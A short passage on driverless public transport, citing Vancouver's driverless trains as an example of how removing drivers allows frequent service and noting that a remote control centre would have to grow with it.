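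Driverless operation can also make frequent service easier to provide. Human Transit gives the example of Vancouver, where driverless trains have run since 1985 and still come every few minutes late in the evening because an extra train does not need an extra driver. For a bus company that cannot find enough drivers, running a bus every ten minutes instead of every 30 may be worth more than a smaller wage bill. More buses would also send more requests to the control centre, so it would have to grow as service increased.
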